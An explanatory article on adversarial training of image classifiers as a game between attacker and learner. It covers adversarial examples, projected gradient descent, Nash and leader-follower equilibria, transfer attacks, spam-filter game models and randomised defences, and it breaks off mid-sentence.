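# Adversarial training as a game between attacker and learner, and what this means for robustness verification

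## What do the attacker and the learner each want, and why call it a game?

Adversarial training is a method from image recognition for making machine-learning models harder to fool. While a model trains, a second procedure keeps altering its inputs to cause mistakes, and the model learns from the altered inputs. This involves two parties with opposed aims, a *learner* who chooses the model and an *attacker* who alters the inputs. Either can be a person or an algorithm, and what it "wants" is only to raise or lower a particular number. The terms for describing this contest come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide.

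### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, scores each class on a fixed list ("cat", "dog", "truck"), and answers with the highest-scoring class. In a neural network, the function is a long chain of simple arithmetic controlled by a large set of adjustable numbers, the *parameters*. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example whose correct class is known. The *margin* is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong ones, so a negative margin means the answer is wrong. If a network gives a photograph of a cat 5 points for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", the margin is 2.

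Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term *adversarial example* in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer of their choosing. Barely visible changes to randomly chosen photographs made AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, label every one of them "ostrich". On handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of the answers correct, while changes about a sixteenth as large, found by search, reduced accuracy to zero.

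In the best-known example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the network GoogLeNet then classified it as a gibbon. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example. They also proposed an explanation for why such small changes can have such a large effect. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of *n* input values, the weights have average size *m*, and the attacker may change each value by at most ε. By moving every value in the direction of its weight's sign, the attacker shifts the sum by ε × *m* × *n*. Each change is tiny, but there are thousands of them and they all shift the sum in the same direction, whereas random noise mostly cancels out.

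A digital image usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. In CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. The usual limit on the attacker's change to these images is 8/255, which lets every colour value move up or down by at most 8. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. This change is about 3% of the full range, often too small for a person to notice, but it can shift the weighted sum above by about 96 times the average weight. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that an ordinary network classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none under attack within this limit.

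### What each side counts

The *perturbation set* is the set of changes that the attacker may make to an input. With the limit just described, it contains every change that moves no single value by more than 8/255. Mathematicians call this an ℓ∞ ball. Another common choice, the ℓ2 ball, limits the overall size of the change and lets a few values move a lot. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the choice of this set as the first step towards any guarantee, because it fixes which attacks the guarantee covers. They wanted the set to represent changes that leave an image looking the same to a person, and they acknowledged that the ℓ∞ ball captures that idea only partly. For example, a model that withstands every change in the set may still fail on a slightly rotated picture.

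The natural objective for both sides is the error rate, the fraction of examples the network gets wrong, which the attacker tries to raise and the learner tries to lower. But the error rate is almost useless for training. Networks learn by following a *gradient*, the list of slopes showing how a quantity responds to a small change in each parameter. A very small change in the parameters nearly always leaves every answer the same, so the slope of the error rate is zero.

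Practitioners therefore optimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth quantity that stands in for the count. The usual choice is cross-entropy. The network converts its scores into probabilities, and cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.1 gives about 2.3.

With a perturbation set and a loss in hand, Mądry and colleagues could write down what the learner should minimise, the *worst-case loss*:

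$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct class, δ for a change from the perturbation set *S*, *L* for the loss, and 𝔼 for an average over examples. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker picks a separate change for each image. Suppose there are two images and three permitted changes to each. If the changes produce losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.0 on the first image and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 on the second, the worst-case loss is the average of 2.0 and 0.5, which is 1.25. The learner looks for the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

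The learner can safely minimise cross-entropy instead of the count of errors because cross-entropy with a base-2 logarithm is never smaller than that count, so lowering the loss lowers an upper bound on the errors. The attacker has no such guarantee. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss a working attack. Suppose there are ten classes and two possible changes to an image. The first change leaves the network nearly undecided, with a probability of 0.11 for the correct class, 0.09 for one wrong class and 0.10 for each of the others. The network's answer is still right, and the loss is about 2.2 using the natural logarithm. The second change gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The answer is now wrong, but the loss is only about 0.7, so the attacker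 picks the first change and fails to cause an error.

Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker minimize the margin instead. A negative margin means the attacker has found an adversarial example, and if the smallest margin that any permitted change can produce is positive, the image has none.

### The vocabulary of games

As early as 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as learning to play a game. To illustrate the terms, suppose a learner can choose between two models. Model A copes well when someone tampers with the edges in an image, and model B copes well when someone tampers with its colours. The attacker can tamper with one or the other. Each entry is the percentage of images the model gets wrong under that attack.

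| | Attacker alters edges | Attacker alters colours |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner picks model A** | 10 | 50 |
| **Learner picks model B** | 40 | 20 |

The learner and the attacker are the *players*. The number in each cell is the attacker's *payoff*, which the attacker maximises. The game is *zero-sum* because the learner loses exactly what the attacker gains. A *best response* is a player's best choice against a particular choice by the other player. The attacker's best response to model A is to alter colours (a payoff of 50 rather than 10), and the learner's best response to altered colours is model B.

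The best responses form a cycle. If the learner picks model A, the attacker does best to attack colours. The learner then does better with model B, the attacker switches to edges, and the learner returns to model A. In every cell of the table, one player would gain by switching. Each of these definite choices is a *pure strategy*, while a *mixed strategy* is a random choice among them with fixed probabilities. If the learner picks model A one time in three and model B otherwise, the attacker gets 30% on average whichever attack it uses. If the attacker picks edges or colours with equal probability, the learner likewise loses 30% on average with either model. When both players mix in this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a *Nash equilibrium*. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies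 has at least one, as long as the players may mix. The parameters of a neural network vary continuously, which gives the learner infinitely many pure strategies, so the theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium in adversarial training.

So far neither player sees the other's choice. With *commitment*, one player moves first and cannot take the move back, and the other sees it before replying (Conitzer, 2016, *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*). The learner's error rate is 50% if it commits to model A and 40% if it commits to model B, so even the better single model has an error rate 10 points higher than the hidden mixture. The learner can also commit to the mixture and keep the error rate at 30%, but only if the attacker knows the odds but not which model was drawn. If the attacker can see which model was drawn, the error rate is 50% a third of the time and 40% otherwise, or about 43% on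 average, which is worse than committing to model B.

Commitment can also help the player who makes it when the game is not zero-sum. In Conitzer's example, the first player earns 1 when both players move at once, but 2 after committing to an action that would be a poor choice in the simultaneous game, because the commitment changes the other player's best response. The order of moves and what the other player sees are therefore part of the game, and they differ among a one-player attack on a fixed model, a concurrent game and a leader-follower game.

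### How an attacker searches

The attacker in the table has only two options to compare. A real attacker on CIFAR-10 has up to 17 whole-number settings for each of 3,072 colour values, and the number of permitted images runs to about 3,780 digits, far too many to try them all. Goodfellow and colleagues used a shortcut called the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeping the parameters fixed, and moves every colour value by the full limit in whichever direction raises the loss. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues made standard, takes many small steps instead of one large one. It starts from a random point in the perturbation set and proceeds as follows.

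1. Compute the gradient at the current image, and move every colour value one small step in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Project the result back into the perturbation set: if a value has gone past its limit, return it to the nearest permitted value.
3. Repeat from the new image, for a fixed number of steps.

In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection, each round computes

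$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Take the red value of 120 again, with its permitted range of 112 to 128, a starting point of 125 and steps of 2. If a higher value raises the loss, the first step leads to 127. The second would lead to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. (The "descent" in the name is a matter of sign: climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

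A longer search can find more of a network's errors. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. They then measured its *adversarial accuracy*, the share of test images it still classified correctly under a particular attack. Within the 8/255 limit, the same network scored 56.1% under the single-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

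To see how much further a better search could go, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated, more damaging points might exist. PGD with random restarts remains the standard reference attack for limits of this kind, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), though public rankings of robust models now use AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. It classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best model trained without regard to attacks.

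### Searching and proving

Adversarial training puts such a search inside the training loop. The attacker alters a batch of images to raise the current model's loss, the learner adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, and the two steps alternate many thousands of times. Verification takes a finished model and tries to determine whether *any* change in the perturbation set can make it fail on a particular image. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish verification from testing and from attacks by its provable guarantees. A successful attack settles the question, because anyone can check the altered image. When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed, which is why Salvatore and colleagues treat every measured adversarial accuracy as an upper bound on the true figure. A verifier reasons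 about the whole perturbation set at once to try to prove that no permitted change makes the model fail. A successful proof is a *certificate* for that image, and it holds against every attacker who stays within the set, including those using methods not yet invented.

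## What separates a one-player attack, a concurrent game and a leader-follower game?

A one-player attack, a concurrent game and a leader-follower game share a payoff but differ in who chooses and in what order. An attacker running projected gradient descent and a verifier both work with a fixed model, so the only choice left is how to change the image. While the learner is still choosing the model, there are two choices to make, and the outcome depends on who can see the other's choice.

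### One payoff, three problems

When the parameters θ are fixed, the attacker has an ordinary maximisation to solve for each example:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

This is the *one-player attack*. Its solution describes one model on one image. It doesn't show whether the learner could have picked a better model, because the learner has no move.

A game needs a strategy for each side that covers every example at once. For the learner, that is the parameters θ. For the attacker, it is an *attack plan* *A*, a rule that assigns a permitted change *A*(*x*, *y*) to every image *x* with correct class *y*. The payoff is the average loss when the plan meets the model:

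$$\varphi(\theta, A) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta,\, x+A(x,y),\, y)\right]$$

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, use a payoff of this kind to compare the possible games for neural networks of a given width and depth. In the *concurrent game*, the learner picks θ without seeing *A* and the attacker picks *A* without seeing θ, though both know the payoff function. A pair (θ\*, *A*\*) is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies if, for every other model θ and every other plan *A*,

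$$\varphi(\theta^*, A) \;\le\; \varphi(\theta^*, A^*) \;\le\; \varphi(\theta, A^*)$$

The left inequality means the attacker cannot raise the payoff by changing plans, and the right inequality means the learner cannot lower it by changing models.

In the *leader-follower game*, one player sees the other's choice before replying. If the learner leads, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{A}\, \varphi(\theta, A)$$

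The operators, read from left to right, give the order of the moves. In min-max, the learner commits to a model, knowing that the attacker will then pick the most damaging plan for that model. In max-min, the attacker commits to a set of altered images, and the learner then fits the best model to them.

### Why the attack is a function of the model and the example

In Mądry and colleagues' worst-case loss, the maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate change for each image. The game above instead takes the maximum outside the average, over whole plans. The two are equal because the attacker sees each example before altering it.

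The argument takes two steps. On any single example, no plan can produce a higher loss than the most damaging permitted change, so no plan's average can exceed the average of those maxima. But one plan reaches it, namely the plan that looks at each example and assigns the most damaging change for that example. So

$$\max_{A}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta,\, x+A(x,y),\, y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

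Gao and colleagues prove this for networks with a continuous loss, where a most damaging change always exists.

An attacker who cannot see the example does worse. Suppose an attacker may brighten or darken each of two images. Brightening produces a loss of 2.0 on the first image and 0.4 on the second, and darkening produces 0.2 on the first and 1.6 on the second. An attacker who sees the images brightens the first and darkens the second, for an average loss of 1.8. An attacker who must apply the same change to both can average at most 1.2, by brightening them.

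The best plan also depends on θ, since a change that fools one network may not fool another. A follower's complete strategy is therefore a function of the model, the image and its correct class. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, define an attack as such a function. In the concurrent game, the attacker does not have the learner's model to use as the first input. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker uses a different model, called a *surrogate*, to work out the altered image, then submits that image to the target in the hope that it makes the same mistake.

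### What each order of play is worth

Moving second cannot hurt a player in a zero-sum game, because a player who has seen the other's choice can always ignore it. This puts the values of the games in a fixed order. Write *v* for the average payoff at a mixed equilibrium of the concurrent game, assuming that one exists. Then

$$\max_{A}\min_{\theta}\varphi(\theta, A) \;\le\; v \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\max_{A}\varphi(\theta, A)$$

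The right-hand inequality follows from considering the model that the learner would commit to as leader. *U* is the highest payoff that any plan achieves against this model. The attacker's equilibrium mixture also achieves at most *U* against it, because the payoff of a random mixture is an average of the payoffs of its plans. At equilibrium, the learner cannot bring the payoff below *v* by switching to this model, so *v* is at most *U*.

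The left-hand inequality follows in the same way. Let *W* be the lowest payoff that any model allows against the plan the attacker would commit to as leader. The learner's equilibrium mixture also allows at least *W* against this plan. At equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching to this plan, so *v* is at least *W*. Gao and colleagues give this proof for a finite set of training images and parameters within fixed limits.

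In the earlier example with two models and two kinds of tampering, the learner has a 40% error rate if it leads with a single model, and the equilibrium value is 30%. If the attacker leads instead, the learner responds to an attack on edges with model A, for a 10% error rate, and to an attack on colours with model B, for 20%. The attacker therefore announces colours, and the resulting 20% error rate is lower than in either of the other two games.

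The gap between 30 and 40 is what the learner loses, and the attacker gains, when the learner shows a definite model. The gap between 20 and 30 is what the attacker loses by showing a definite attack. The two gaps can differ, as in a game from Gao and colleagues where the learner's two options yield payoffs of 0 and −*a* in one row, and −1 and 0 in the other, with *a* between 0 and 1. With *a* = 0.5, the values are −0.5, −0.33 and 0, so the learner's gap is twice the attacker's. If both gaps are zero, the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies and the order of moves doesn't affect the payoff.

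Confusing the order of moves leads to false reassurance. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (2026) describes a game in which a defender sets a system's parameters and an attacker replies after seeing them. The calculation divides the attacker's options into regions. Finding the best defence for each region separately would be simpler, but it would allow a different defence in each, as if the defender moved second. A single defence has to face all the regions, so the method uses the same parameters in every one. Similarly, for image classifiers, finding a network to withstand each attack separately does not produce a single network that withstands every attack.

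### Committing to odds instead of a model

In the same example, a learner who committed to a mixture and hid the draw kept the error rate at the equilibrium value of 30%. This holds in every finite zero-sum game. Let there be finitely many models and attacks, let *M*ᵢⱼ be the payoff when attack *j* meets model *i*, and let *p*ᵢ be the announced probability of model *i*. An attacker who knows the odds but not the draw expects attack *j* to yield the average of *M*ᵢⱼ over the models, and picks the attack with the highest average. (Choosing at random among attacks would not help, because an average of several numbers cannot exceed the largest of them.) The learner therefore solves

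$$\min_{p}\, \max_{j}\, \sum_i p_i M_{ij}$$

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this equals the value that the attacker can secure by mixing attacks, and both equal the equilibrium value *v*. Conitzer concludes that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the best mixed strategies to commit to are the same as the Nash equilibrium strategies, so the learner loses nothing by revealing its probabilities before the attacker moves.

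Revealing the draw removes the benefit, as in the example, because the learner's expected payoff is then an average of the models' worst cases, and that average cannot be lower than the best single model's worst case. The draw also has to stay hidden during use, because an attacker who can query the same drawn model many times may work out which one it is.

### A measured case: transfer attacks on ImageNet

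Fenaux and colleagues measured how much a learner loses by revealing, rather than keeping secret, whether it deploys a *defended* model, built to withstand adversarial examples, or an ordinary undefended one. The attacker has no access to the learner's model and chooses which kind of surrogate to prepare the altered images on.

They collected 190 publicly available models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and dropped nine that failed to work with one or more of the attacks. They used 18 of the remaining 181 as surrogates and the rest as targets. The CIFAR-10 targets were 12 undefended and 66 defended models, and the ImageNet targets were 68 undefended and 17 defended models. They ran nine attacks, with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on 5,000 ImageNet test images, and averaged the error rates over the targets of each kind.

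These are the percentages of ImageNet images that the targets got wrong under VNI-FGSM, a many-step relative of the fast gradient sign method:

| | Attacker uses an undefended surrogate | Attacker uses a defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner deploys an undefended model** | 58.16 | 34.84 |
| **Learner deploys a defended model** | 30.01 | 36.41 |

The attacker does better when its choice matches the learner's, and the learner does better when they differ, so no cell is stable, as in the example with edges and colours.

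If the learner leads with a definite choice, it deploys a defended model and the payoff is 36.41, because with an undefended model it would be 58.16. If the attacker leads, it uses a defended surrogate, which guarantees a payoff of 34.84. An undefended surrogate guarantees only 30.01, because the learner will reply with a defended model.

For the concurrent game, let *q* be the probability that the learner deploys an undefended model. At equilibrium, *q* must make the attacker's two options equally good. Otherwise the attacker would use only the better one, and the learner would have a definite reply to it. So

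$$58.16\,q + 30.01\,(1-q) = 34.84\,q + 36.41\,(1-q)$$

Collecting terms gives 23.32*q* = 6.40(1 − *q*), so *q* is 6.40/29.72, or 21.53%. In the same way, the probability *p* that the attacker uses an undefended surrogate must make the learner's two options equally good:

$$58.16\,p + 34.84\,(1-p) = 30.01\,p + 36.41\,(1-p)$$

This gives 28.15*p* = 1.57(1 − *p*), so *p* is 1.57/29.72, or 5.28%. With either probability, the payoff is 36.07. The three values are therefore 34.84, 36.07 and 36.41. Having to reveal a definite choice makes the learner worse off by 0.34 percentage points, or about 17 images in 5,000, and would make the attacker worse off by 1.23 points.

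The learner leaves the model undefended a fifth of the time mostly because the payoff counts all errors, including those the model makes without any attack. The undefended ImageNet models misclassified 24.22% of unaltered images and the defended ones 28.34%. An attack prepared on a defended surrogate added 10.62 points to the undefended models' error rate and 8.07 to the defended models', but the undefended models still made fewer errors because they started 4.12 points lower. If the payoff counted only the errors that the attack adds, both players would settle on defended models and disclosure would do no harm in this case.

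Fenaux and colleagues studied 18 such games, one for each combination of nine attacks and two datasets. Disclosure reduced accuracy in 11 of them, by 0.05 to 1.04 points in five CIFAR-10 games (0.46 on average) and by 0.02 to 0.64 points in six ImageNet games (0.33 on average). It did not reduce accuracy in the other seven. In one of these, VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, both players use defended models, the error rate is 29.47%, and neither player would change models after seeing the other's choice. If the errors on unaltered images are subtracted from all 18 tables, disclosure causes a loss in only four games.

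A real attacker can also choose among attacks. When Fenaux and colleagues allowed this, disclosure cost 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

They conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. The numbers support this in a narrow sense. The learner is assumed to commit to a definite choice, defended or undefended, and reveals only that choice. A learner who announced "undefended with probability 21.53%" and hid the draw would still hold the attacker to 36.07, so the learner is worse off from revealing the draw, not the policy. The choice of surrogate mattered much more than disclosure. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack prepared on an undefended surrogate added 4.61 points to the error rate, while the best prepared on a defended surrogate added 17.19. Earlier evaluations had used only undefended surrogates, and so underestimated transfer attacks on defended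 models by a factor of up to 3.7.

### Which threats fit which game

The right game depends on what each side can observe before its choice becomes final.

| Situation | Who sees what | Problem to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tests a finished model | The attacker sees the model, and the learner has no move | One-player attack |
| The attacker has the parameters, or can query the model freely | The attacker sees the learner's choice | Min-max, learner leads |
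| The attacker prepares images on a surrogate | Neither sees the other's choice | Concurrent game |
| The learner announces odds and hides the draw | The attacker sees only the odds | Min-max over mixtures, with the concurrent game's value |
| The learner refits a filter to a spam campaign already under way | The learner sees the attack | Max-min, attacker leads |

Fenaux and colleagues assign *white-box* attacks, which use the model's parameters, and query attacks to the leader-follower game, because in both the attacker can react to the learner's model. They assign transfer attacks to the concurrent game and consider them the most realistic of the three, because companies usually keep their parameters private and limiting the number of queries can weaken a query attack. The first reason does not apply to models whose parameters are public.

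An attacker with a limited number of queries learns only part of what there is to know about the model, and so falls between two rows of the table. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's payoff then lies between the equilibrium value, which the attacker could secure by ignoring the query answers, and the min-max value, which is the most the attacker can get when the learner picks the best single model. A learner who does not know how many queries the attacker has made can plan for the min-max value.

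The same reasoning applies outside image recognition. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), a defender decides where to place sensors in a network, and the attacker scouts the network before attacking. Because the attacker sees the actual placement, not just the probabilities used to choose it, the defender is a leader who commits to a pure strategy.

A leader-follower game can also have several leaders. Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018) study this case in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, motivated by spammers who write generic templates and send them to many organisations. The learners all train their models at the same time, and the attacker then looks at every model and picks one attack to use against all of them. The learners therefore play a concurrent game among themselves and a leader-follower game against the attacker.

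### Why the spam-filter papers disagree about who leads

Much of this theory began with email. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) starts with a filter trained as if nobody would tamper with the messages. The spammer then finds the cheapest set of changes that gets each message through, and leaves a message alone if the changes would cost more than its delivery is worth. For example, a spammer will not disguise an advertisement so thoroughly that it no longer sells anything. Finally, the learner finds the best filter against those changes.

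Gao and colleagues classify the game studied by Dalvi and colleagues as simultaneous. Dalvi and colleagues do define a Nash equilibrium, but they leave open whether one exists in general and mainly analyse a sequence in which each player moves once. The spammer responds to the original filter, then the learner works out that response and changes the filter. This isn't a leader-follower equilibrium either, because the spammer assumes that the filter is unaware of any tampering, whereas a leader would anticipate the new filter.

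Liu and Chawla (2009), in *A Game Theoretical Model for Adversarial Learning*, make the spammer the leader and let the learner respond by retraining. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, reject that order because spammers would then disclose how future messages will differ before the learner commits to a filter. The learner would only have to fit a model to the altered messages. In Brückner and Scheffer's own game, the learner leads because a spammer can test messages against the filter in use before sending them.

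They also explain that a learner should not rely on a Nash equilibrium unless the spammer plays rationally, the game has only one equilibrium, and the spammer has no information about the filter. A spammer who can probe the filter violates the last condition.

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, study the concurrent game, in which attacker and learner move at the same time. They point out that email providers and credit-card companies do not publish full descriptions of their security measures, so it is usually too pessimistic to assume that the attacker knows everything. They say that the choice of game depends strongly on the application. A leader-follower game fits if the attacker can find out about the model before acting, and a repeated concurrent game fits if the learner can keep adding the attacker's latest moves to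 the training data.

These positions are compatible, because filtering is a cycle. The provider releases a filter, spammers adapt, the provider refits it, and spammers adapt again. A game with one move each covers only part of that cycle. The learner leads if the game starts with the release of a filter, and the spammer leads if it starts with a campaign. If each side prepares its next move before seeing the other's, the game is concurrent. In practice, the side that adapts more slowly is the leader. For example, spammers can launch many new campaigns against a filter that stays in place for a year, but a provider that retrains every hour can respond to a campaign while it is still running.

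Later papers that put the attacker first also have a defender who responds. In *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries*, by Chivukula, Yang and colleagues (2021), the attacker manipulates the data and the neural network then retrains on it. In *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025), the attacker moves first and the defender then strengthens an algorithm that finds groups in a network, such as circles of friends. This order suits a defender who can retrain before the attack has done its damage. For a model that stays in use unchanged, it gives the most optimistic result of the three orders, since max-min is the lowest value in a zero-sum game.

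The ranking of the values depends on the game being zero-sum, and spam filtering often is not. A fraudster wants profit, while an email provider wants to catch spam without blocking legitimate messages, so one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss. Leading can then be an advantage. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) studies the order of play. In one of its models, the learner fits a logistic regression, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum, and the people it classifies can change their features by a limited amount to get a better score. The paper proves that these people are never worse off leading than following.

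When the game is not zero-sum, two replies can be equally good for the attacker but do different amounts of harm to the learner, so the leader can't be sure how much harm the follower's best response will do. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* defines a "strong" equilibrium, in which the attacker breaks such ties in the defender's favour, and a pessimistic one, in which the attacker breaks them against the defender. Brückner and Scheffer take the pessimistic view and choose the filter whose cost is lowest when the spammer picks the most harmful of the equally good replies.

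## Does the game have an equilibrium, and does randomising help the learner?

Whether adversarial training has an equilibrium depends on what each player may choose and what the payoff measures. Nash's theorem does not settle the question. Papers that seem to contradict each other on this mostly study different games.

### Two classifiers with opposite weaknesses

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) begins with an example small enough to check by hand. Inputs are points on a line, and the two classes, "minus" and "plus", are equally common. Every minus input is at 0, and the plus inputs are split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any input by at most 1. The learner has two classifiers. The *left* one answers "plus" below −½ and "minus" elsewhere, and the *right* one answers "plus" above ½ and "minus" elsewhere.

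Without an attack, each classifier gets a quarter of the inputs wrong, namely the plus inputs on the side it labels minus. Under attack, each gets every input wrong. Against the left classifier, for example, the attacker moves the minus inputs to −1 and the plus inputs at −1 to 0, and leaves the other plus inputs in place because the classifier already gets them wrong.

Suppose the learner tosses a coin to choose the classifier. The attacker can fool the left classifier by moving a minus input to −1, or the right one by moving it to 1, but no single move fools both. Attacks on minus inputs therefore work half the time. Plus inputs still fail every time, because both classifiers answer "minus" at 0. The overall error rate is 75% instead of 100%. If the attacker sees the result of the toss before moving, the error rate returns to 100%.

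The attacker has to randomise too. If it always moved minus inputs to 1, the learner could use the left classifier every time and reduce the error rate to 50%. If the learner has only these two classifiers, the players are at a mixed Nash equilibrium when both toss coins.

### Why a pure equilibrium can fail to exist

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that a version of the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. There are two classes, both of which occur everywhere in the input space, and the learner may draw any boundary given by a continuous function. The attacker pays a cost λ, between 0 and 1, for each input it moves. (A second version charges for distance.)

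The proof starts from any classifier and the attacker's best response to it. Moving an input is penalised, so the attacker moves only inputs that the classifier gets right and that are close enough to the boundary to push across. In the strip on the plus side of the boundary, as wide as the attacker's limit, the attacker moves every plus input out and leaves the minus inputs, which the classifier already gets wrong. The strip now contains only minus inputs, so the learner would do better to answer "minus" there, and the original classifier is not a best response to the attack. This holds for every classifier, so no pair of deterministic choices is an equilibrium.

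The argument that no pure equilibrium exists depends on the attacker facing a penalty for moving inputs. Suppose there is no penalty, and the two classes follow bell curves of standard deviation 1 centred at −1 and 1. An attacker with a limit of 0.5 can shift every input 0.5 towards the other class, including inputs that are already misclassified. The curves are then centred at −0.5 and 0.5, and the best boundary is still at 0. Neither player can gain by changing, so this is a pure equilibrium, with an error rate of 30.9% instead of 15.9%. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge such equilibria but regard them as unrealistic, because the attacker would have to alter every image that, for example, a self-driving car's camera might receive. A penalty makes sense for an attacker who wants to avoid detection, but the worst-case loss that Mądry and colleagues defined doesn't include one.

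Pinot and colleagues also proved that, with the cost, a mixture can improve on any single classifier. The mixture uses the original classifier with probability α and otherwise the learner's best response to the attack, which answers "minus" in the strip. The minus inputs in the strip, which were always misclassified, are now classified correctly with probability 1 − α. The attacker can now also move plus inputs from further away into the strip, but this succeeds only with probability 1 − α, so it isn't worth the cost if 1 − α is less than λ.

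The theorem requires α to be larger than both λ and 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, the original classifier must keep more than 90% of the weight. With λ = 0, no value of α meets this condition, so the theorem does not cover an attacker who can move inputs without penalty.

### When mixed equilibria exist

Meunier and colleagues drop the cost and let both players randomise. The learner chooses a probability distribution μ over parameters. The attacker may spread each input over several permitted positions, which turns the original data into a new distribution *Q* of altered examples. The payoff is

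$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\;(x,y)\sim Q}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

This payoff is an average over models when *Q* is fixed and an average over altered examples when μ is fixed, so it is linear in each player's choice. A minimax theorem by Fan shows that min-max and max-min are equal for such a payoff under two further conditions. First, any blend of two strategies must itself be a strategy, which holds for probability distributions. Second, the attacker's set must be *compact*, which roughly means that a sequence of attacks cannot approach a limit outside the set. It is compact here because there is a maximum distance that any input can move. The loss must also be bounded and must not drop suddenly as altered inputs approach a limit.

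The attacker then always has an optimal strategy, and the learner can get as close to the equilibrium value as desired. For the learner to reach it exactly, Meunier and colleagues also require a compact set of parameters and a loss that does not jump upwards at the limit of a sequence of parameters. Cross-entropy meets the condition on the loss. The error count may not meet it if ties count as errors, because a sequence of networks can classify an image correctly by ever smaller margins and reach a tie in the limit. With finitely many classifiers, an exact equilibrium always exists.

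### If the learner can choose any classifier

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that a pure equilibrium exists when there are two classes, the payoff is the number of errors, the attacker is not penalised for moving inputs, and the learner may assign any measurable region of the input space to the positive class.

The example on the line shows how this is possible. A classifier that always answers "minus" gets half of the inputs wrong whatever the attacker does. The attacker can move every plus input to 0, where no classifier can tell it from a minus input, so every classifier gets at least half wrong. These two choices form a pure equilibrium with an error rate of 50%, compared with 75% for the coin toss.

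For two equally common classes, Pydi and Jog give the lowest achievable worst-case error rate as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - D)$$

*D* is the share of each class left unpaired after pairing as many plus inputs as possible with minus inputs no more than twice the attacker's limit away. The attacker moves both members of each pair to the point halfway between them, so any classifier must get one of the two wrong. In the example, every input has a partner, so *D* is 0 and the error rate is 50%. If the attacker could move inputs by only 0.4, there would be no pairs and *D* would be 1. The learner could then avoid all errors by answering "plus" wherever the distance from 0 is more than ½.

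This pairing argument proves that the order of moves does not matter in any space where every two points have a midpoint, but it does not guarantee that a best region exists. For ordinary coordinates, Pydi and Jog get the full equilibrium from a different property. Let *v*(*A*) be the share of a class that the attacker can move into region *A*. Then for any two regions,

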